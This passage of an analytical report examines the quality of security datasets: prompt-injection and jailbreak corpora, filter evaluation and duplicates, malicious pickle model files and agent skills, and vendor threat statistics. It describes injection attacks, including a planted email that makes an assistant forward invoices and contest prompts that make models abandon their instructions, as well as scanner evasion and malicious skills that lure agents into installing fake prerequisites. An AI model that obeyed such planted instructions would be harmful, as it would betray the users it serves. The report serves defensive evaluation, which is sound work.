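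Jafarikhah and colleagues tested whether six language models could score more than 31,000 CVE records from their descriptions alone. GPT-5 matched the recorded answer on user participation for 89% of the records, compared with 63% for always choosing the most common answer. On the difficulty of the attack, it matched 84.7%, hardly better than the 83.9% from always choosing "low". The models often failed on the same records, and combining their answers helped only slightly.

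Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute many of these shared failures to descriptions that lack the necessary facts. Wrong scores in the records could produce the same pattern, because the study treated those scores as correct. To tell these causes apart, several experts would have to rescore a sample of the disputed records with access to the code and the fix.

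## Datasets of attack prompts

Wrong labels do further damage in datasets of attack prompts, because developers use the labels to train software. Many companies put a filter in front of a language model to catch prompt injections and jailbreaks. The filter scores each incoming text, and the application blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Developers train the filter on prompts labelled as attacks or harmless, then test it on other labelled prompts. In the accounting firm example, a filter could have read the attacker's email before the assistant did. Whether it caught the hidden sentence would depend partly on whether its training data contained similar text.

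### Four kinds of prompt

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of review paper), distinguish injections from jailbreaks more precisely. An attack is an injection only if there are instructions from a developer or user to override. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks only the shop's rules. Tricking a model that has no such instructions into explaining how to build a weapon is only a jailbreak.

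Some prompts openly ask for something harmful, such as help making a weapon, without using any trick. Others are harmless but look suspicious because they use the same words as attackers, such as a security trainer's question about how hidden instructions work.

The text alone does not always show whether a prompt is an attack or an ordinary instruction. The sentence about forwarding invoices was an attack because it came from a stranger's email. If the accountant had typed it, it would have been an ordinary instruction. A dataset that stores only the text and a label loses this distinction.

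Many datasets use one "malicious" label for several of these kinds. The training pool in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) combines harmful prompts from AdvBench, harmful and harmless ones from JailbreakBench, and injections from deepset's collection. A separate review with the same short title, *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), released JailbreakDB, which has 445,752 prompts labelled as jailbreaks and 1,094,122 harmless ones. The jailbreak label also covers harmful requests that use no evasion technique, but another column records whether a prompt uses one, so users can separate the two. A developer who trains on the main label alone may get a filter that reacts mostly to harmful topics and could miss the invoice email, whose topic is harmless.

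In their main experiment, Hong and colleagues tested attacks and defences with 100 harmful requests from three benchmarks smaller than JailbreakDB. They did not use JailbreakDB itself, so their results are not evidence about its quality.

### HiddenLayer's three grades

The best-known attempt to rank these datasets comes from a security company. In May 2025, HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) sorted twelve of them into three grades:

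| Dataset | Rows | Labels listed | HiddenLayer's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended** | | | |
| Qualifire benchmark | 5,000 | 60% benign, 40% jailbreak | Few apparent label errors; "jailbreak" includes injections |
| xxz224/prompt-injection-attack-dataset | 3,750 | None | Harmless inputs combined with several injection methods |
| yanismiraoui/prompt_injections | 1,000 | None | Simple attacks in several European languages |
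| jayavibhav/prompt-injection-safety | 60,000 | Benign, injection, harmful request | A mixture of harmless and malicious prompts |
| **Use with caution** | | | |
| jayavibhav/prompt-injection | 327,000 | Half benign, half injection | Limited range of methods |
| deepset/prompt-injections | 662 | 63% benign, 37% malicious | Mostly tries to provoke politically biased answers |
| **Not recommended** | | | |
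| HackAPrompt | 602,000 | None | Contest data with a narrow goal |
| imoxto/prompt_injection_cleaned_dataset | 535,000 | None | Repackaged HackAPrompt data |
| geekyrakshit/prompt-injection-dataset | 535,000 | Half "0", half "1" | Merged from other sets; some "0" prompts are not harmless |
| Lakera/mosscap_prompt_injection | 280,000 | None | Contest data with much repetition |
| Two small sets by cgoosen | 82 and 83 | 14% benign, 86% malicious in one | Each probably one person's contest entries |

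HiddenLayer has three general complaints about public data. Attacks become outdated because model developers fix the weaknesses and filter developers train on the known examples. That training raises filters' scores without making them better at catching new attacks. Labels group different problems together, such as a request for toxic text and a real attempt to take over an application. Much of the data also comes from hacking contests in which every player pursued the same artificial goal.

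HiddenLayer calls the grades its researchers' "professional opinion". Those researchers develop HiddenLayer's injection detector, and the company offers datasets and consulting, so it benefits if readers distrust free alternatives. The Orange review nevertheless reuses the grades.

HiddenLayer's grades are not entirely consistent. It counts the lack of labels against HackAPrompt and mosscap but recommends two datasets that it also lists as unlabelled. One of them, yanismiraoui's, consists of injection attempts, so a user could treat every row as an attack but could not use the dataset to measure false alarms. HiddenLayer also criticises the imoxto dataset for label noise while listing it as unlabelled.

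As a check, HiddenLayer sent prompts from three of the better datasets and from HackAPrompt to three language models and counted refusals. Each combination of model, label and dataset averaged about 250 prompts. The models rarely refused the harmless prompts. They also refused HackAPrompt's prompts much less often than the malicious ones from Qualifire and yanismiraoui. HiddenLayer took this as support for its low opinion of the contest data.

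The main weakness of this check, as HiddenLayer points out, is that models obey the most dangerous attacks rather than refuse them. A collection of attacks that always worked would therefore be refused as rarely as a collection of cooking questions. The check also suits harmful requests better than injections. A model has little reason to refuse to print a silly phrase, so a low refusal rate doesn't show whether HackAPrompt's players achieved the contest's goal of getting models to abandon their instructions.

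### From one contest to many datasets

HackAPrompt was a 2023 contest in which players tried to make a model drop its assigned task and print a set phrase, usually "I have been PWNED". The imoxto dataset repackages the players' submissions, and HiddenLayer found it especially unreliable at the contest's hardest levels. The geekyrakshit dataset merges several other datasets. HiddenLayer does not name them, but it gives the same row count for geekyrakshit and imoxto, so HackAPrompt may be one of them.

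Researchers have also turned submissions from the contest into training data with new labels. Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, started from a release of practice submissions. They removed very short entries, such as "Hello!", and those from the hardest levels, which they considered mostly unintelligible. They labelled the rest as malicious. For harmless examples, they used sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia.

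Most of Shaheer and colleagues' classifiers scored almost perfectly. One neural network mislabelled only 130 of 40,086 test texts, and Naive Bayes, a much simpler method based on word frequencies, mislabelled 301. The task was probably too easy, since word frequencies were enough to do this well. The classifiers had to distinguish contest entries from encyclopedia sentences, whereas an email filter has to distinguish an attacker's request from a colleague's. Shaheer and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks probably cover only eight types.

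They also replaced the contest's target phrase with random letters and digits, so that a classifier could not rely on the word "PWNED". But they seem to have done this before removing duplicates. If so, two identical submissions would have received different random strings, and a search for exact copies would have missed them.

Developers often split datasets at random, which can put copies of the same prompt in both the training and test data. Suppose a merged dataset contains a prompt three times, and a developer puts 80% of the rows in the training data and 20% in the test data. If one copy is in the test data, the chance that the other two are too is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so there is a 96% chance that the filter was trained on that prompt.

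Damianakis and Psounis built PICorpus, the largest recent merger of attack datasets, from twenty public datasets to test PIAtlas, their classification of injection methods. None of the datasets they surveyed used a standard set of attack categories, so a common format is useful in itself. PICorpus contains 444,498 distinct attack instructions, but they removed only exact duplicates, so its size overstates its variety. It includes entries from LLMail-Inject, a contest with 208,095 distinct prompts. If all of these are in PICorpus, one contest supplies nearly half of it. The researchers analysed LLMail-Inject separately when they counted how common each method was, because its near-duplicates would have dominated the results.

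Benchmarks without contest data can also contain fewer distinct attacks than their size suggests, because their makers combine a few attack templates with many tasks. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) notes that the roughly 35,000 cases in the BIPIA benchmark come from about 50 templates, and that the 84 cases in WASP come from two.

Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label the attack methods in 8,663 PICorpus records. One of them labelled 300 of these records without seeing the model's answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the two sets of labels scored 0.97 for the six broad classes and 0.92 for specific techniques. The labels describe how an attack works. PICorpus contains no harmless prompts, so researchers cannot use it to measure a filter's false alarms.

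### What duplicates do to test scores

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) compares two ways of splitting data built from shared templates into training and test sets. When the researchers split the data at random, the filter classified every test prompt correctly, but 70.1% of those prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When they instead withheld three types of attack from training and tested mostly on those, accuracy fell to 75.5%. Part of this drop would occur even without near-copies in the data, because an unfamiliar type of attack is harder to recognise.

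In another case, copies made almost no difference. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that 21.3% of the 1,964 test prompts in Aegis-2.0, a public safety dataset, overlapped with the filter's training data. The developers removed the 199 exact matches and measured *F1* again. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, with 1 as the best possible score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

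The score went from 0.8229 to 0.8230, so the filter's result did not come from memorising those prompts. However, the test kept the near matches, and the audit's percentage works out to over 200 of them.

The same audit shows that a search for matching wording can easily miss translated copies. The filter's training data overlapped with 27.1% of a Russian test set for prompt injection, but with only 0.07% of an English test set containing translations of the same prompts. The filter had already trained on many of these attacks in Russian.

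Developers can prevent much of the problem by keeping related prompts in the same part of the data. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend dividing LLMail-Inject by team, since each team tended to submit many versions of one idea. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) keeps each original prompt with all its paraphrases.

Overlap between datasets is also avoidable. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, screened more than 30 datasets and chose 14 for a closer audit. In each, at most 5% of prompts shared a run of 13 words with the other datasets of the same class, and at most 5% closely paraphrased a prompt in those datasets. This comparison cannot detect repetition within a dataset, which HiddenLayer noticed in mosscap, one of the 14. Narendra also counted all of mosscap as attacks, although HiddenLayer describes it as a mix of malicious and harmless prompts.

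### Scores on unfamiliar sources

A filter can learn a dataset's quirks even if no prompt appears twice. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The filters were small classifiers that used a language model's internal activity as it processed a prompt. Fomin first ran the usual test, on new prompts from the datasets the filters had trained on. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained the filters on the rest, and tested them on the one left out.

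The measure was *AUC*, the chance that a filter gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. With one language model, AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets, so the filter ranked 8.8% of pairs wrongly instead of 0.4%. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Fomin's explanation is that filters partly learn to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a filter that recognises one of these eleven can label its prompts correctly. A separate classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. One of the harmless datasets consists of emails from the energy company Enron. A filter that has learned to treat office email as harmless would do well on that dataset but might let the attacker's message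 to the accountant through.

This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. Some of the drop probably comes from attacks that appear in only one dataset. Differences in labelling may also contribute, since a filter that has learned one definition of "malicious" will seem to make mistakes on a dataset labelled with another. Fomin tried several standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, but none closed the gap.

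JailbreakDB may allow the same shortcut on a larger scale. Its jailbreaks come from 48 sources and its harmless prompts from 14, and if a source supplies only one kind of prompt, recognising the source reveals the label.

### Failed attacks in LLMail-Inject

LLMail-Inject simulated an assistant much like the accounting firm's. Players tried to write an email that would make the assistant send a message to a specified address when its user asked about other mail. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. Software could check each result exactly, because the assistant either sent the right message or did not.

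That is a major advantage over jailbreak datasets, where someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Hong and colleagues had an automated judge rate the same saved answers twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the disguised version. The share judged harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

The record of success is exact, but it doesn't show which prompts were attacks. In the first phase, fewer than 1% of submissions got past the defences and produced the right message. About half of all submissions failed at least partly because a defence detected them, and 34,000 of those had still made the assistant try to send an email. A developer who trained a filter on failed submissions as harmless examples would teach it to let attacks through.

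Abdelnabi and colleagues labelled prompts in two steps. They counted 29,011 unique prompts as attacks because these had triggered the email tool. A language model then judged most of the others. In the first phase, it labelled 104,583 as injections, 23,911 as unclear and 9,452 as not injections. The researchers warn that the last two groups may still contain attacks. They checked 200 labels by hand and agreed with 198, which suggests that the labels are reliable overall. The check is weaker evidence for the "not injection" group, which makes up about 7% of the model's labels, because a random sample of 200 would include only about 14 of them.

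The contest also provides evidence that older attack collections had become outdated. Under 5% of the attacks in earlier benchmarks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but 32% of those replayed from LLMail-Inject did. For GPT-5, the success rates were at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks and 22.8% on LLMail-Inject. The tasks differ between benchmarks, so not all of this gap comes from better attacks.

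LLMail-Inject is now a public dataset that anyone can train on, so it will become outdated too. The LLMail-Inject paper suggests using the dataset to generate new attacks. In the paper's test, a language model summarised the successful methods and wrote 500 new prompts, of which 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against the stronger GPT-5.2.

HiddenLayer's complaint about narrow contest goals also applies here, since nearly every player was trying to send the same email. The methods seem to carry over to some other tasks. When reused unchanged, 37% of the attacks worked on GPT-4o in a simple coding assistant, compared with 58% in the original setting. Reworded versions got GPT-4o to upload a file in 28% of cases and delete a calendar entry in 45%.

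### False alarms on harmless prompts

Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench to measure what a filter wrongly blocks. They trained three filters on a mixture of public attacks and harmless prompts, and tested them alongside four existing filters. They used an ordinary test set and 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and the instructions given to AI models. They took 872 of these prompts from public collections and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. Two people separately judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they disagreed on one.

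The best of the three trained filters had an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test but blocked 31% of the harmless prompts from public collections and 48% of the specially written ones. A simple list of suspicious phrases, which uses no machine learning, made the same kind of mistake. It flagged 23% of the harmless security prompts but caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test.

No threshold allowed any of the trained filters to keep F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking at most 10% of the harmless prompts from public collections. Many of these harmless prompts scored close to the most obvious attacks, so a threshold that let them through would also have missed many attacks.

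Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training data. The false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the specially written test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. The added prompts resembled the specially written ones, and the filter had apparently learned their style rather than what makes a prompt harmless. With only their own test prompts, Shire and Kim would have concluded that the problem was solved.

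These percentages do not predict how much a filter would block in normal use, because few ordinary prompts discuss security. But Shire and Kim calculate that even at the much lower false alarm rate for ordinary prompts, only 7% of the best filter's alarms would be real if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack.

For PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim accepted the attack labels in the public datasets without checking them. They describe one source, deepset's collection, as coming from real deployments, but HiddenLayer describes most of the attacks in it as attempts to provoke political bias. Wrong attack labels could distort the F1 scores, but not the false alarm rates, which were measured on separately checked harmless prompts.

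### Whether flawed datasets still allow comparisons

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reasonably defends public datasets against these criticisms because they "improve comparability with prior work" and because researchers who write their own attacks may build in their own assumptions. If every filter is tested on the same flawed dataset, the flaws might affect all of them equally, and the best filter would still rank first.

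That works only if the flaws don't favour one filter over another, but mixed labels often do. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 "malicious" prompts, of which 700 are injections and 300 are plainly harmful requests. An injection filter catches 95% of the injections and correctly ignores the harmful requests, so it flags 665 prompts. A general safety filter catches only 70% of the injections but 95% of the harmful requests, so it flags 775. The safety filter scores higher, although the injection filter would protect the accounting firm better.

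Filters can also differ in their exposure to the test data. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of one filter against competitors' published results, warns that popular public datasets almost certainly appear in the data used to train the language models behind modern filters. It treats this as a problem for the whole field rather than for particular products. But one developer may also have trained a filter directly on a dataset that another developer deliberately excluded, which would give the first filter an advantage when both are tested on that dataset.

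The choice of test can even reverse the ranking of two filters. In PIDS-Bench, a simple filter based on word frequencies blocked 33% of the specially written harmless prompts, while the best neural filter blocked 48%. On harmless prompts from public collections, the simple filter blocked 46% and the neural filter 31%. A buyer's choice of filter could therefore depend on which result they saw.

Published results often leave out false alarms. *Gate AI* found that the false alarm rate was the figure least often available for competing filters. A filter that blocked every email would have perfect recall, so readers cannot rank products by recall alone.

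Public datasets are more useful for exposing bad filters than for identifying good ones. If a filter misses many old, widely published attacks, a buyer has good reason to reject it, provided the labels are right. A high score is much weaker evidence that a filter is good, because it may have been trained on the same prompts or learned to recognise their source.

HiddenLayer recommends testing filters in the application they will protect. This is good advice, even though HiddenLayer sells such tests. Companies can do part of this testing without an attack dataset. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran their contest's defences on 1,000 real Enron emails. The text classifier flagged none, and a language model acting as judge flagged 5%. The judge caught 99.4% of the first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool, while two versions of the classifier caught 60% and 68%. The accounting firm could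 run the same check on a month of its own mail. Nearly every message would be harmless, so nearly every alarm would be false, and the firm would learn how much legitimate work each filter would interrupt.

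## Lists of malicious models and files

A prompt filter does not protect against code hidden in a model file, because that code can run before anyone types a prompt. Companies check file hashes against lists of known malicious files and also run scanners that look for suspicious contents.

### How a model file runs code

A model file consists mostly of *weights*, the numbers that the model learned in training. Some formats, such as Safetensors, store only data, but Python's pickle format also stores instructions for rebuilding the model, which the loading program follows. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO* that one instruction can fetch a function from the user's computer and another can call it. Ordinary model files use these instructions to reassemble the model's parts, while a malicious file uses them to run operating system commands as soon as the victim loads it. The command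 often opens a *reverse shell*, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's server that lets the attacker control the victim's computer.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%).

### What an indicator identifies

In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models to Hugging Face. It later published seven indicators for them: four file hashes, two repository names and one IP address.

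| Indicator | Example from the list | What it identifies | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | 1733506c… (40 characters in full) | One exact file | The attacker changes the file |
| Repository name | glockr1/ballr7 | Whatever the account holder has uploaded there | The attacker opens a new account, or someone else takes over the name |
| IP address | 107.173.7.141 | A server, whoever is using it | The attacker moves, and another customer gets the address |

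Indicators differ in *specificity*, meaning how few harmless things they match, and in *lifetime*, meaning how long they stay valid. A hash does well on both, but attackers can avoid it very easily because changing even one character of a file changes its hash. For example, the SHA-1 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 2fd4e1c6, but replacing "dog" with "cog" gives a hash that begins de9f2c7f.

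Attackers also change files for ordinary reasons. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes malicious models from two accounts, baller423 and star23. The models' code differed only in the server's address and port number, but this gave them different hashes.

IP addresses go out of date sooner. The security company NSFOCUS extracted four from nine star23 models. According to its *AI Supply Chain Security*, two belong to research or education networks in South Korea and Sri Lanka and have no earlier attacks on record. The other two belong to a German hosting company. One of these was last seen in an attack in December 2019, as part of a network of hijacked computers, but a different customer may have been using the address then.

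A repository name can also change owners. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* warns that someone can register an abandoned name on Hugging Face and upload a different model under it. An attacker may therefore take over a trusted name, and a name listed as malicious may later belong to an innocent user.

### Similarity hashing

Similarity hashes let a tool look for near matches instead of exact ones. According to *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025), the ssdeep method scores a pair of files from 0 (no detectable overlap) to 100 (identical), while the TLSH method gives a distance that is 0 for an exact match. Either method might link the star23 models to one another.

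Krawczyk and colleagues propose these methods for AI, along with *deep hashing*, in which a neural network turns features such as a model's weights or architecture into a short binary code. They report no tests on malicious model files. The evidence comes from ordinary malware, where *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) found that no single approach did well on every measure.

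If an attacker adds a kilobyte of code to a copy of a one-gigabyte model, a similarity hash of the whole file may show only that it closely resembles the harmless original. If the attacker adds the same code to a different model, the two malicious files may look unrelated. Hashing the pickle instructions separately from the weights should help, and ReversingLabs listed ordinary hashes for both the packaged models and the pickle files inside them. But nobody will know how well similarity hashing works on models until someone tests it on a large set of malicious and harmless ones.

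### How many malicious models scans have found

The published lists contain very few models, but several teams have scanned Hugging Face on a larger scale. Their counts depend on what they consider malicious. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent". *Models Are Codes* (2024) narrowed its results by analysing the code and reviewing it by hand. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) and *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) ran the models and watched what they did.

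| Source | Scanned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious features; no count of confirmed attacks |
| *Models Are Codes* | More than 705,000 models | 91 malicious, including some demonstrations |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* | 77,974 models | 23 flagged, all confirmed by hand |
| Ali and Case | 145,000 models, 105,000 of them from Hugging Face | 41 confirmed, all from Hugging Face |

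Protect AI's count is equivalent to one suspicious model for every 27 repositories. The other three studies found one malicious model in every 2,600 to 7,700 on Hugging Face. Most of this gap comes from differing definitions, since many harmless models can run code.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that Hugging Face's scanner flagged only 38% of 13,466 files that used unsafe formats. The other 62% could have carried an attack, but that doesn't mean the scanner missed that many attacks.

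### How often scanners are right

Ali and Case ran several existing scanners on 10,000 of the models they had collected. At least one scanner flagged 565, but only eight of these were malicious, a precision of 1.4%. Their own tool, ModelShield, caught five of the eight, so the full collection probably contained more than the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found.

They also compared the scanners on those 41 models and on an independent set of 84 files labelled malicious and 252 labelled benign:

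| Scanner | Caught of ModelShield's 41 | Caught of the independent 84 | False alarms on 252 benign files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield was guaranteed a perfect score in the first column because it had found those 41 models itself. On the independent set, it missed 37 files but raised no false alarms. Sixteen of the missed files only print text, so they count as misses only if a harmless payload makes a file malicious. Another contains no payload, and Qin and colleagues also examined it and judged it benign, so its "malicious" label was wrong.

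Qin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had marked 21 pickle files in the popular repositories they examined as "unsafe", and all 21 were benign. Most were image-recognition models that use getattr, a common Python function that attackers can also use. *Models Are Codes* had earlier reported 3,775 uses of that function in models, none of them malicious. The 21 files are weak evidence of the label's precision elsewhere, though, because attackers' models rarely become popular.

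JFrog, which sells a scanner, announced in March 2025 that its analysis eliminates more than 96% of other scanners' false positives on Hugging Face. But *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that JFrog's scanner marked harmless models as "Unsafe" if they contained a Keras Lambda layer, a feature for adding custom code.

Attackers can test a file against public scanners before uploading it. Scanners that search for known dangerous functions may miss unfamiliar ones, or fail to open unusual or damaged files. Ali and Case tried 29 published evasion variants, and none of the existing scanners caught them all. ModelShield caught all 29, but a tool that runs the model can miss code that waits for a certain input or a later date.

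### Demonstrations and real attacks

According to JFrog, most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face are attempts by researchers or bug bounty hunters to show that code can run. One payload opens the calculator on a Mac. Ali and Case's list fits this pattern. Of its 41 models, 33 have "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution) in their names, nine come from one account, and 35 had no recorded downloads. Bounties may have encouraged some of these uploads, as Protect AI has run a bounty programme for model file flaws on Huntr since October 2024.

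Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One opened a reverse shell and was downloaded 108 times in three days. The other collected details about the computer and sent them to outside servers. Both have "test" in their repository names, so they too could have been someone's experiments.

The star23 models are just as hard to classify. JFrog suspected that the authors were researchers, because one model carried a warning not to download it and the nearly identical baller423 model connected to an address on a South Korean research network. But JFrog also objected that a harmless demonstration would not connect to a real server. When it let a decoy computer connect to the attacker's server, no commands arrived, and the connection ended after a day. Users had reported another star23 model as dangerous, however, and JFrog took them to be victims. ReversingLabs likewise thought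 that the two models it found looked like a proof of concept, although Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimates that they stayed online for more than eight months.

Both indicator lists that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce may therefore come from experiments, so they are weak evidence of how criminals attack AI companies. Defenders should still block the files, because a working reverse shell is dangerous whatever its author intended.

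Other cases are much clearer. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated an OpenAI release and installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) traces the attack to a script called loader.py, so a scanner that checked only the model's weights would have found nothing. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but these were "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, so the count can't be used to estimate the number of victims. Rapid7, another security company, found model files on Hugging Face that installed remote-control malware.

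### Malicious add-ons for AI agents

In 2026, attackers also began to target *skills*, packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that tell an AI agent how to do a task. The agent OpenClaw has a public registry of skills, ClawHub, where anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, skills displayed fake error messages that tricked users into pasting in a command that installed password-stealing software.

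Estimates of its size grew quickly. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that Koi Security first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and that Bitdefender then found more than 824 among over 10,700. By 5 February, the security company Antiy had counted at least 1,184. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) says these came from twelve accounts, and that 677 came from one of them.

Later counts used different rules. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, counting renamed copies separately, but its authors did not have time to review every skill they flagged. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) started with 66,157 skills from April, narrowed them to 2,473 candidates, and confirmed 627 as malicious by running them and reviewing the evidence. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) covered 67,453 skills, of which 206 had a "malicious" verdict and 25,504 a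 "suspicious" one.

The malicious share ranges from 12% in Koi's audit to 0.3% in Koc's data. ClawHub's growth and the removal of bad skills probably explain part of the drop, so it doesn't show that either count is wrong. *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026) gives a much higher "36.8% malicious-skill rate". That is close to the 38% of skills that were suspicious or malicious in Koc's data, so it may include many skills that only raised a warning.

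Scanners disagree even more about skills than about models. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one. This is partly because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal, which mainly recognises known malware, flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions to agents, flagged 14 of the malicious skills and 19,209 of the suspicious ones. In *Context Matters* (2026), all five scanners agreed on 33 of 27,111 skills from another marketplace.

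*After the Party* (2026) checked scanners against a reviewed reference set and found that they caught between 22% and 61% of the cases they should have flagged. Requiring several scanners to agree would therefore discard many real attacks. The paper concluded that neither a single scanner nor a majority vote can replace a review of the cases.

A large collection can also contain little variety. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public repositories, and 607 of them used the same trick of asking the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. A detector could catch 86% of this collection by recognising that trick alone.

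Lists of skill names go out of date quickly too. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 skills confirmed in *From Instructions to Exploits* were still identifiable in ClawHub's registry. The other names no longer help block downloads, but a company can still use them to check what its staff installed in the spring.

### Files that are not on any list

A file's absence from a list is reassuring only if the list covers most malicious files. Suppose one file in 2,500 is malicious and a list contains 10% of the malicious files and no harmless ones. For a file that is not on the list:

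chance that it is malicious = (1/2,500 × 0.90) / (1 − 1/2,500 × 0.10) ≈ 1/2,800

Finding that a file is not on the list barely changes the odds that it is malicious. If an attacker made a new file for one particular company, its hash could not be on any list yet, so the check would miss it.

A clean scan can be equally uninformative if the scanners couldn't read the file, so users need to know which scanners could. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* describes two malicious Skops files that received an overall label of "Safe", although none of the scanners supported that format.

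A data-only format such as Safetensors removes the danger of pickle instructions without relying on a list, but it would not have protected anyone who ran the script in the fake OpenAI repository.

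## Company threat reports and their figures

A security team cannot check a company's claim that attacks have doubled the way it can check a file's hash against a published list, because the company usually keeps the underlying logs, prompts and customer records to itself. Readers have to judge the figure by what the company could see and what it gains from being believed.

Most of these reports are about attacks that use AI, so readers can easily mistake their figures for evidence about attacks on AI systems.

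### What each author can see

| Author | What the author sees | What the author mostly misses | What a reader can check | What the author gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company reporting misuse of its models | Accounts, prompts and the model's actions | Events on the victims' computers, and misuse of rival models | Indicators, if the report includes them | A name for vigilance, and publicity for what its models can do |
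| Security firm reporting on its customers | Attacks on customers' networks | The attackers' prompts, and everyone who isn't a customer | File hashes and CVE identifiers | Sales |
| Organisation surveying managers | The managers' answers | The events themselves | The questionnaire and sample, if public | Attention, often for a product |
| Government agency | Victims' reports, sometimes secret intelligence | Attacks that nobody reported | Counts, if the agency publishes them | Support for its advice and its budget |

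Google belongs in the first two rows because it develops the Gemini models and sells security services. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers attackers' misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. On the same day, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presented the trend together with a Google product that uses Gemini for defence. The findings may well be right, but a finding that little had changed would have been less useful for promoting the product.

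Google can check its own records when attackers use Gemini, but if they use another model, it has to infer AI's role from the evidence they leave behind. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes such a case from May, in which Google had high confidence that a model had helped a criminal group find a flaw in a web administration tool and write code to exploit it. The code had textbook formatting, detailed help menus and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. The formatting and menus are weak evidence because careful programmers produce them too. The invented score is better evidence, since a criminal has little reason to put one in an attack tool.

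Readers can sometimes check part of a figure. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, which uses its models to look for flaws in software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, the security firm VulnCheck could find only 126 published CVE records resulting from them. Anyone can read those records, but the other findings may include real flaws awaiting repair, duplicates and mistakes, and the public can't tell how many of each.

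### From a survey to a forecast

Suppose the owner of the accounting firm reads that 30% of firms had an "AI security incident" last year, and concludes that the firm will probably have one soon. That conclusion depends on several premises:

1. The firms that answered are similar to other firms, and to this one.
2. The survey asked the question that the headline implies.
3. The respondents shared one definition of an AI security incident.
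4. They knew about their incidents and reported them honestly.
5. Next year will be like last year.

Even if all five hold, the figure supports a 30% chance in the coming year, which is too low to justify "probably". At that rate, the chance would take two years to pass 50% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%), assuming the years are independent.

The first premise often fails because people are more likely to answer surveys on subjects that concern them. Suppose a surveyor invites 1,000 firms, of which 100 have had an incident. If 40% of the affected firms answer but only 20% of the others do, the surveyor receives 40 answers from affected firms and 180 from the rest. The survey rate is then 18%, when the true rate is 10%. Inviting 10,000 firms would still give about 18%, but with a smaller margin of error.

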